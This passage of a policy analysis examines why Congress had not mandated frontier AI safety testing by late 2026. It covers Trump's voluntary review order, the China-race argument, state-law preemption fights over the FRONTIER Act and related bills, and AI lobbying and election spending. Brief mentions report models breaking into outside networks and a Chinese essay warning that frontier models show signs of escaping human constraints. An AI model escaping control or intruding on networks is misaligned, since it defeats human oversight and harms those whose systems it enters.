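By mid-2026 the administration had moved partway back toward testing. On June 2 Trump signed the order on voluntary review, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It requires the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

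Two law firms saw the order as a real change. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) contrasted it with Trump's "largely hands-off approach", and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. The second claim is a little too strong, given CAISI's earlier agreements, but the order did give testing the president's own backing and the intelligence agencies a role in it.

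Trump nearly refused to sign the order, walking away in May from a draft that would have given the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026). Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived it together with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles. David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised Trump on AI, had led the effort to stop it. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Action Plan, called the order a mistake because he thought it was "teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime."

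The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. This limits what officials can do under the order, but it does not bind Congress or commit the president to a veto. Still, it shows the most the administration would accept, which was a month of voluntary government testing before release.

The quarrel inside the White House also shows that Trump's hostility could change. His own staff persuaded him in one direction in May and in the other in June.

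### The China argument, step by step

Opponents of mandates point to the race with China. "America is in an AI race against China," Cruz said when he introduced the SANDBOX Act. Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026 that "whoever wins super intelligence wins," as Stan reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). Speaker Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), a hostile account, lays out the reasoning that once technological primacy counts as national security, anyone who slows American AI endangers the country.

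Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The country that leads in AI will be the more secure one.
2. A testing mandate would slow American developers.
3. China will not slow its own developers.
4. A mandate would therefore make the United States less secure.

There is good evidence for the first step. Transformer cites reports that the NSA was using Mythos, an Anthropic model, for offensive cyber operations, so better models can already give a country an advantage in espionage. But a lead does not protect a country from its own systems, such as the models that broke into outside networks in 2026. It also shrinks quickly if a rival steals a model. RAND, a research organization that often works for the US military, doubts that anyone yet knows the best strategy. Clark, in *Import AI 473*, summarizes its advice as spending money now to keep options open. That advice fits equally poorly with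 treating speed as all that matters and with committing early to slowing down.

The second step depends on how long the tests take and how large the American lead is. Trump put the lead at about a year and called that a lot, according to 观察者网's *美研究员发出“末日警告”，特朗普：一点不担心* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg. A 30-day review would use up about 8 percent of that year. Neo Research, an AI safety group in Asia, estimated a smaller lead, putting the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro three to six months behind the Western frontier, Transformer reports. Thirty days is between a sixth and a third of that lead, and the 90 days in Trump's abandoned draft would have been between half and all of it.

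These figures overstate the loss in one respect. A developer can train its next model while the government tests the last one, so a 30-day review would delay each release by a month without the delays accumulating.

Other provisions could slow developers more. The Commerce Secretary could hold up a release for 135 days by issuing the FRONTIER Act's provisional and final orders one after the other, a delay longer than the whole lead on Neo Research's lower estimate. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company used a model internally. Because developers now rely on each new model to help build the next one, a delay at that stage would also slow research. Opponents also fear that a light rule would become stricter, a complaint Ball made even about a voluntary one.

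So the second step is a weak argument against requiring a short test but a fairly strong one against a power to block releases. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its June 2026 policy proposals. According to Transformer, it asked for mandatory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models but said CAISI should not be able to approve or block their deployment.

For the third step, Trump relied on a claim about China's President Xi. In a social media post on September 14, 2026, which Solender linked to, he wrote that Xi had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". On November 3, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

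That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In his September post, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

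China's cabinet put a draft AI law on its agenda in 2023, and three years later officials were still promising to speed up the work. But China has had binding rules since August 2023, when it began requiring security assessments for many generative AI services offered to the public. These assessments deal mostly with political content and provide little information about whether a model can help build a weapon. But they show that a government can require tests before release and still have an AI industry that competes near the frontier.

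China may well keep racing while it regulates. If so, the third step is true if it means that China will not slow down, but false if it means that China will impose no rules. And if a country can race and regulate at the same time, the second step looks weaker.

Even if all three steps are correct, a mandate makes the country less secure only if the delay harms security more than the tests improve it by catching a dangerous model. Neither Cruz nor Trump has offered an estimate of either effect.

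The administration has not put speed above everything else in its own decisions. In June 2026 it imposed the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw a model. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are powerful enough to train large models, to approved Chinese customers. Defenders said the sales would keep China dependent on American hardware. They may be right, but a president whose overriding aim was to preserve the lead over China would have found it harder to allow the sales than to accept a month of testing.

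### Supporters of testing who also invoke China

Many supporters of mandates also want the United States to win the race with China. Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, quotes Hickenlooper saying that American frontier models should be better than every rival's because the technology could "dominate the globe." Hickenlooper approves of the companies' pace but doubts that AI needs unlimited ability to improve itself. He notes that the country already regulates nuclear weapons and requires airplanes to meet rules before they enter service, and he wants lawmakers to work out comparable safeguards for AI.

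Republican sponsors have reasoned in the same way, and their bills show concern about the rivalry with China. Romney and Reed called their approval bill the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Hawley, months before he introduced S. 2938, proposed a bill to cut American AI research and investment off from China.

Fear of China therefore doesn't predict how a member will vote on testing. Whether the member thinks frontier models are dangerous is probably a better predictor. A member who believes that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen will accept some delay to find out, while one who thinks the danger is invented will object to even a week. Trump said both that the danger was a hoax and that the race mattered most, and the first claim matters more to the case against testing.

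### Trump's statements from September to November 2026

Trump's position on AI risk varied over the autumn. On September 10 a reporter asked whether he worried that AI would cause human extinction. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee, had just put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10 percent. Trump said he wasn't worried about it at all, but was worried about losing the race. Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026) also describes staying ahead of China as his priority.

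Three days later Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, but he was not against some guardrails, according to Duster's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026). In the "HOAX" post the next day, he argued that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). At the UN he promised to encourage AI and rejected global control of it.

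On September 29 he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same day, he signed the accord on outside auditors with six companies, and Cruz blocked Warner's bill.

Trump's actions fit the phrase about a smart president better than the word "hoax." A president who believed the dangers were wholly imaginary would have had no reason to order classified tests of hacking ability or sign an accord on audits. Trump seems to have wanted the power to act on AI risks at his own discretion, through orders and deals he could change. A statute would reduce that discretion, whatever he thought of the tests.

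Trump sounded more accommodating after the midterm elections, in which Republicans lost both chambers of Congress, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) interpreted his remarks about AI in the interview, broadcast on November 8, as a sign of flexibility. According to IT之家's *特朗普称AI风险可控，但不介意设置监管护栏* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters story, he also said he was willing to work with Democrats on AI, though it was unclear how far his openness went.

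The change is smaller than it looks, because he had accepted "some guardrails" in September, the day before he called the danger a hoax. The offer to Democrats matters more, since from January no AI bill can pass either chamber without them. But "guardrails" could mean anything from a published safety plan to government approval. Congress has never sent him a mandate, so nobody knows whether he would veto one.

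### The objection that no mandate passed under Biden

Congress came no closer to requiring safety evaluations before Trump's election than after it, which is evidence against the view that his election stopped a mandate. At the time, Biden supported testing and had ordered reports on it, Democrats controlled the Senate, and Schumer had made AI a priority. Yet none of the AI bills that the Senate Commerce Committee approved in July 2024 required evaluations, and Romney and Reed did not introduce their bill to mandate them until after the election.

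The usual reply is that Congress was just getting started. ChatGPT, which brought AI to most voters' attention, appeared in November 2022, and committees seldom finish a bill on a new technology within two years. The July 2024 votes came late in the Congress but were progress. On this account, a second Congress under friendly leaders would have built on them, perhaps by making voluntary tests compulsory, but the election cut the process short. The collapse of the December 2024 talks, with Republicans about to take over the Senate, gives the reply some support.

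The reply is reasonable about timing, but it assumes that Congress was moving toward a mandate. Nothing in the July bills committed Congress to one, and the bipartisan House task force did not propose one. Republicans also controlled the House throughout 2023 and 2024, so even then a mandate passed by the Senate would have had to get past Speaker Johnson.

If Kamala Harris had won the presidency and every congressional race had gone as it did, the chance of a law would have been somewhat better but probably still low. Republicans would still have had 53 senators and control of the House, Cruz would still have chaired the Commerce Committee, and Johnson would still have decided what reached the House floor. Harris would not have vetoed a mandate, and some Republicans might have felt freer to support one without a president of their own party to defy, but others would have resisted it harder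 because a Democrat wanted it.

A Harris win would have made much more difference in the executive branch. She would almost certainly have kept Biden's executive order, so developers above the threshold would still have had to report their test results to the government. Outside testing would have stayed voluntary until Congress passed a law.

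## The view that the fight over state laws blocks agreement

While Congress debated, California, New York and Illinois passed laws regulating frontier models, so anyone drafting a federal bill now has to decide what happens to such state laws. Congress can displace state laws on a subject by passing its own, which lawyers call preemption.

On this view, a testing mandate has become tied to the preemption of state AI laws. Many of the Republicans who would consider federal duties for developers want Congress to override state laws in return. Many Democrats refuse to give up state laws for the duties on offer. A sponsor therefore loses votes whether or not the bill includes preemption, and neither version gets 60 votes in the Senate, even if far more than 60 senators want frontier models tested.

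### What each side would give up

The case for a single national rule starts with the fact that a developer trains a model once and sells access to it in every state. The developer can't practically train a separate version for California, so a California rule about training or testing becomes a rule for the whole country, although voters elsewhere had no say in it. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A commentary in Lawfare similarly treats the development of AI as a national matter but much of its use as a local one, such as a school district's policy on when teachers may use it.

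Differing state rules also cost money. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports the argument that consistent national standards would support innovation better than a growing collection of state laws. Some Democrats agree. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act for its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

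For frontier models, the cost of complying with different state laws looks small so far. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but a company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by a Washington think tank, found that the strictest state proposals failed and that those that became law mirror what companies already do. The companies these laws cover also spend billions of dollars on AI.

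The argument is stronger for laws that states might pass in the future. If ten states each required an audit by an organization they had approved, a developer might have to undergo ten audits of the same model. One state could also require a company to publish test results that another required it to keep secret.

Defenders of state laws answer that these are the only binding American rules written for catastrophic risks from frontier models. If Congress displaced them and the federal law proved weak, or a hostile administration declined to enforce it, states could not fill the gap, and Congress might not return to the subject for years. Congress has been trying for much longer to pass a general privacy law and has failed, partly because of the same dispute over preemption.

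But the existing state laws do fairly little to require outside evaluation. After California's governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, the main state proposals focused on transparency and dropped that bill's liability for developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A transparency law does not require a developer to let anyone else examine its model. Someone who cares mainly about evaluation could reasonably trade several such laws for one federal audit requirement, provided the audits actually began and a later administration could not easily stop them.

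### The ten-year moratorium and the 99–1 vote

The first attempts at preemption offered no federal rules in exchange. In May 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium to President Trump's budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulated AI models or automated decisions. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterward that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no.

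The budget bill appealed to the moratorium's supporters because Senate rules limit debate on such bills, so 51 votes are enough to pass them. But each provision has to affect federal spending or revenue. Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of a new $500 million fund.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected. Her state had recently passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name or likeness. The exemption covered only laws that did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics said this condition greatly weakened it. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She argued that Congress should pass its own protections for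 children and for privacy before it stopped the states from acting.

Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

That margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once he had lost. Republicans had 53 seats and Vice President Vance could break a tie, so they could have kept the provision even if three Republican senators had voted against it. The provision's failure implies that at least four would have done so. Seventeen Republican governors had also asked Congress to take it out, so the dispute divided Republicans as well as the two parties.

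The vote is also weak evidence about whether senators would accept a bargain, because the moratorium's supporters had not offered one. A senator could vote to remove a moratorium that came without testing requirements and still accept preemption later in a bill that required strict testing.

### The defense bill, the December order and the White House's terms

Trump asked for preemption again in November 2025, calling for "one Federal Standard" and suggesting that it go in the annual defense bill, the NDAA. House Republican leaders explored the idea but dropped it in early December. Thune called the measure "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. He suggested that a compromise the White House was working on might let states keep regulating some areas of AI, but said "both sides are kind of dug in."

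The defense bill was a harder route than the budget bill in one respect, because it needed 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats could therefore block it without the Republican defectors they had needed in July. Republican leaders would also have risked a bill that nearly always passes for a provision that 99 senators had just voted to remove in another form.

Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with those laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he also told his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress.

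The White House published its legislative recommendations in March 2026. According to Biometric Update, it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with a minimally burdensome national standard. States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They would also keep control over where companies build AI infrastructure and over their own use of AI in schools and policing. They would lose the power to regulate AI development, which is the power relevant to testing frontier models. The White House advised against creating a new federal body to write AI rules and did not ask Congress to require evaluations.

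A dispute in Utah that winter suggests that the administration objected to the duties themselves as well as to differences between states. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill proposed by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter against it. An official worried only about conflicting rules might have asked Fiefia to copy California's definitions and deadlines, but the White House called the bill "unfixable". Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator, which shows that a Republican could survive the administration's disapproval on this subject, though many things affect primaries.

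### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had chaired the House task force, was willing to offer federal duties in return for preemption of state laws. He spent months looking for a Democrat to join him, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts finally agreed. She wrote that she came to support a bill because of the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattacks.

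On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, which it defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, a law firm's summary, it would also have required third-party audits and protected whistleblowers. Penalties could reach $1 million a day. The draft would also have written CAISI into law, but only to produce voluntary standards and guidelines.

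In return, states would have lost for three years the power to regulate the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people used or deployed them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) calls the relevant section "Federalization of State laws". The word "federalization" was meant to make the change sound milder, since state attorneys general could still have enforced the new standards, although those standards would have been federal. Roll Call noted that the draft made no legal distinction between federalization and preemption.

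The draft would have overridden some state laws without replacing them. According to a document from Trahan's office that Roll Call quoted, it would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with a federal substitute. It would also have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. Neither has much to do with catastrophic risk. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but objected that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

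Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group for AI safeguards, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said it would turn the current floor, a minimum that states may exceed, into a federal ceiling that stops them from requiring more. That week ARI was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

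Trahan got little support from her own party. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, DLA Piper reports. On the other side, the White House had been skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists industry, labor and civil society groups among the opponents. Obernolte could offer the bargain only because it included preemption, which was also the main reason safety groups refused it.

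### The FRONTIER Act's narrower and permanent preemption

Obernolte and Trahan answered some of these complaints seven weeks later with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which kept the part of the draft on frontier models. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called that "fast for Congress on anything". Trahan's office presented the bill as a revision with narrower preemption.

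The bill's audit duties would depend on a company's size, but the Commerce Secretary could block a model from any frontier developer. A developer would count as "large", and need a yearly compliance audit, if over three years it had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It would count as "very large", and also need risk assessments by a licensed organization, if it had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

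The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) displaces state requirements for developers in three areas:

1. disclosure about catastrophic risks,
2. outside audits and verification relating to those risks,
3. reporting of safety incidents.

States could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. California's training-data law would probably survive. State attorneys general could sign up to receive developers' reports on incidents and risks, and could sue for penalties, although states could no longer write the rules being enforced.

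However, the sponsors dropped the three-year limit. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that preemption would now be permanent. He said it would also start immediately, while the private auditing market would take years to set up. He added that loose drafting might displace laws protecting patients and consumers. ARI also complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, although the June draft had included protections for them.

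Carson was largely right about timing. Preemption would begin on enactment, because the bill gives no later date for it. From the start, developers would also have to publish a report with each new model, and the Secretary could issue emergency orders. But large developers would have a year to publish their safety plans and arrange their first compliance audits. The more demanding assessments would begin a year after the Commerce Department first licensed an organization with the capacity to do them. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, but the bill sets no deadline for the first license. If the department issued one as soon as its rules were due, the assessments would begin about 18 months after enactment. The assessments would never begin if it issued no license, and states still could not require their own.

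The bill leaves some doubt about how much state law it would preempt. It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. A state could argue that its existing law imposes no new obligations. But the ban on enforcing laws would then have very little effect, so a court might well read it as covering existing laws too.

Carson's worry about patients and consumers has some basis in the third area. The first two areas are tied to catastrophic risks, but the third covers reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including any "material failure of a safety mitigation". If a state required developers to report cases in which a medical chatbot gave dangerous advice, a company could argue that the FRONTIER Act displaced that requirement, even though no catastrophe was possible. Drafters could fix this by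 adding the words "catastrophic risk" to one paragraph.

They could also close the timing gap by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement took effect. ARI has said that it would accept narrow preemption under certain conditions. Its requirements for a federal law include independent assurance that developers meet standards and a clear procedure for stopping dangerous deployments. On paper, the FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to meeting both. The permanent ban is harder to settle because one side values it for being permanent and the other finds it unacceptable for the same reason.

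The bill would also have restricted the president, because its emergency orders would have been the only way for any federal official to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Trump had preferred to handle such cases at his own discretion, so preemption alone might not have won his support.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracking page, lists no action after July 23, when the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, sought a September markup, where he wanted to add language on containing models. Kelley reported that he had in mind an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The House did not mark up the bill before the election.

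### The November proposals that keep stronger state laws

In November 2026, after Democrats had won both chambers, two proposals took the opposite approach and would leave stronger state laws in force. One was Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which keeps its independent audits and its power to block models. Obernolte did not join her. His absence fits the view that he would support a bill only if it preempted state laws, though Trahan also needed him less because Democrats would control the House in two months.

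The other was the outline of the SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. It would impose much more on developers by requiring government testing. The 18-month delay in the December draft is about as long as the shortest wait for the FRONTIER Act's assessments, but state laws would remain in force in the meantime.

| Text | What developers would have to do | What states would lose | For how long | Main objections |
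|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Publish safety plans, undergo outside audits, report incidents | Laws on the development of AI models | Three years | Safety groups and House Democrats opposed preemption; the White House was skeptical of strict duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The same, with risk assessments for the largest developers and emergency orders | Rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Permanently | ARI objected to the timing, breadth and permanence of preemption |
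| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Undergo independent audits and obey orders blocking a model | No stronger protections | Not applicable | Obernolte did not sponsor it; it conflicts with the White House's recommendations |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Submit models to government testing | No stronger protections | Not applicable | It conflicts with the White House's recommendations |

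Maloy's support shows that at least one Republican will back a strict mandate without getting preemption in return. But one House member's position is little evidence of how many Senate Republicans, if any, would do the same.

### The vote arithmetic

If every Republican in the current Senate supported a bill, it would still need seven of the 47 Democrats, counting the independents who caucus with them, to reach 60 votes. Some Republicans would oppose any mandate, so it would need more than seven.

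No senator has had to vote on a mandate, so nobody knows how the Senate would split. The following numbers are invented to show how the bargain can fail. "Narrow" preemption displaces only state rules on catastrophic risk, as in the FRONTIER Act. "Broad" preemption displaces all state rules on AI development, as in the June draft.

| Invented group | Senators | Votes if state laws stay | Votes with narrow preemption | Votes with broad preemption |
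|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who reject any preemption | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Democrats who accept narrow preemption | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Democrats who accept broad preemption | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Republicans who want testing but defend state powers | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Republicans who insist on at least narrow preemption | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Republicans who insist on broad preemption | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
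| Republicans who oppose any mandate | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **53** | **45** | **34** |

In this imaginary Senate, 80 members would vote for some kind of mandate, but no version gets more than 53 votes. Adding narrow preemption of state laws gains 12 Republicans and loses 20 Democrats. Broadening the preemption gains 15 more Republicans but loses another 20 Democrats and the six Republicans who defend state powers.

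The version that keeps state laws starts with 53 votes, so adding preemption would bring it to 60 only if it gained at least seven more votes than it lost. Preemption could gain 12 Republicans, so the bill could lose no more than five Democrats. It would reach exactly 60 if 15 of the 20 Democrats who reject any preemption accepted a narrow form. It would also reach 60 without preemption if seven more Republicans agreed to leave state laws alone.

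Broad preemption does badly because so many Republicans in the example oppose any mandate. Even with the votes of all 33 other Republicans, the bill would need 27 Democrats. The familiar figure of seven Democrats is based on a united Republican party, which is a reasonable assumption for a bill that only displaces state laws but a poor one for a bill that also regulates developers.

The result depends on the invented numbers. If only five Republicans opposed every mandate, for example, and the other 15 joined those who accept narrow preemption, the narrow version would pass with 60 votes. The stalemate example shows only that a stalemate is possible when most senators want a law. Whether the Senate of 2026 was in that position depends on how many Republicans would have accepted a mandate on at least some terms.

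### How well the dispute explains the record

The history of the House bills fits this explanation well. Preemption brought Obernolte into the negotiations but lost Trahan support in her own party. She then rewrote the bill without him to keep stronger state laws. The draft that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar negotiated in September also included preemption, so members of both chambers were considering the same bargain.

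Both sides also had reasons to wait. State legislatures can usually act faster than Congress. Each new state law made developers more eager for a federal one and strengthened the bargaining position of those who supported regulation. Opponents could hope that the Justice Department would defeat state laws in court, which would give them much of what they wanted without any federal duties. From the summer of 2026, Democrats could also hope for better terms after the midterms. Waiting for these reasons can delay a deal that both sides would prefer to no law, even when both are negotiating in good faith.

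This explanation fits the years before 2025 much less well. No state enacted a frontier safety law in 2023 or 2024, and preemption played little part in the Senate's AI bills of that period, yet Congress came no closer to a mandate. S. 2938 would not preempt state laws, and it stalled in Cruz's committee without a vote. Cruz never scheduled a markup, where he could have proposed adding preemption. That weakens the possible reply that the bill lacked Republican votes because it offered no preemption.

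A more serious difficulty for this view is that the administration never offered to accept a testing requirement in exchange for preemption. It backed preemption in the defense bill and in its March recommendations, and it opposed Utah's bill outright. Obernolte and Trahan were both willing to make a trade but disagreed about the terms. The White House, however, wanted to override state laws whether or not Congress regulated developers, and settling the details of preemption would not have changed its view of developers' duties.

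The dispute over state laws probably explains why the House sponsors could not hold a coalition together in 2026, but not why so few Republicans sought one. In January, Democrats will hold at least 51 Senate seats, so a bill that keeps state laws and has every Democrat's vote would need at most nine Republican votes to reach 60, compared with 13 now. But Trump could still veto the bill, and he could demand that it preempt state laws in exchange for signing it.

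## The view that industry money and lobbying stopped it

Preemption was also the top priority in Congress for much of the AI industry. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the companies a mandate would regulate used their money to stop it.

AI developers certainly had a motive to oppose a law. Three days of fines under S. 2938 would cost a developer more than OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in all of 2025. With that much at stake, lobbying is worth the money even if it only slightly lowers the chance of a law. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a few firms with a lot to lose organize more easily than millions of people who each gain a little. A testing mandate fits his description well because a handful of developers would bear the costs, while the benefits would be spread across everyone.

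### Federal lobbying, 2023 to 2026

Companies that lobby the federal government must file quarterly reports on their lobbying spending. OpenAI reported about $260,000 for 2023 and Anthropic about $280,000, and each spent about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The older companies spend far more. Meta spent more in 2025 than any other company in any industry, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026).

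The last column of the table gives the number of each company's lobbyists who reported working on AI at least once in 2025. The figures come from *Generative Influence*, a report for Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026).

| Company | Lobbying in 2025 | Lobbying, April–June 2026 | Lobbyists reporting AI work, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $6.0 million | 55 |
| Google (Alphabet) | $13.1 million | $3.6 million | 45 |
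| Microsoft | $9.4 million | $2.7 million | 63 |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.25 million | 28 |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $2.0 million | 28 or fewer |
| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | $1.2 million | 28 or fewer |

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, hired 42 such lobbyists.

The dollar figures cover every subject a company lobbies on. Meta's lobbyists worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy as well as AI, and Anthropic's on export controls and defense contracts as well as safety standards. The reports list subjects and sometimes bills, but companies don't have to disclose which side they took. OpenAI's early reports, for example, list S. 3312, the Thune–Klobuchar bill, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, but they don't show whether OpenAI wanted it to pass.

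Tanglis and O'Grady counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 in 2022. They write that this surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI." The count is a poor basis for that conclusion because it includes anyone who mentioned AI, self-driving vehicles or data centers even once in the year. The lobbyists' employers include Walmart, the American Hospital Association and the tax-software company Intuit, which have little reason to care whether the government tests frontier models. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). That is less than 5 percent of the $2.8 billion in fees for all subjects recorded in LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*.

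Some published totals are probably too high. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million for July to September 2026, up 23 percent on the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the previous quarter, but the companies' own reports add up to about $4.4 million. The gap may be due to double counting, because a company's own figure is supposed to include what it pays outside firms, and adding those firms' reports counts that money again.

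### Three networks of election money

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, began in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Andreessen Horowitz's two founders gave it $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna personally gave $25 million.

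Leading the Future has announced much larger sums than its filings show. In April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, while Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from a tracker of election filings, lists $80.8 million by December. The announced sums include money raised by affiliated nonprofits, which don't have to disclose their donors. Announcing a large figure also helps a group that wants politicians to fear it.

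Public First, the opposing network, wants stronger safeguards. Citation Needed's *Networks* names Anthropic as Public First's main funder, though Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the network's nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million.

Meta has its own committees, which focus on state politics. *Paying for Power* (thereformcompass, 2026) puts four of them at more than $65 million in total, but *The AI influence network's power players* (Axios, 2026) reports $45 million for one and $65 million for two others. The committees had spent only $1.9 million by June 2026, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker.

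| Network | Raised | Spent on elections |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $80.8 million in its super PACs' filings | $37.6 million in 50 races, by December 2026 |
| Public First | More than $80 million by June 2026, by its own account, including its nonprofit | $20.8 million by July 2026 |
| Meta's committees | $65 million to $110 million, depending on the account | $1.9 million by June 2026 |

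By late June 2026, committees favoring stronger safeguards had spent nearly $28 million on elections and those favoring lighter rules about $22 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is wrong about elections.

### How a company can press Congress

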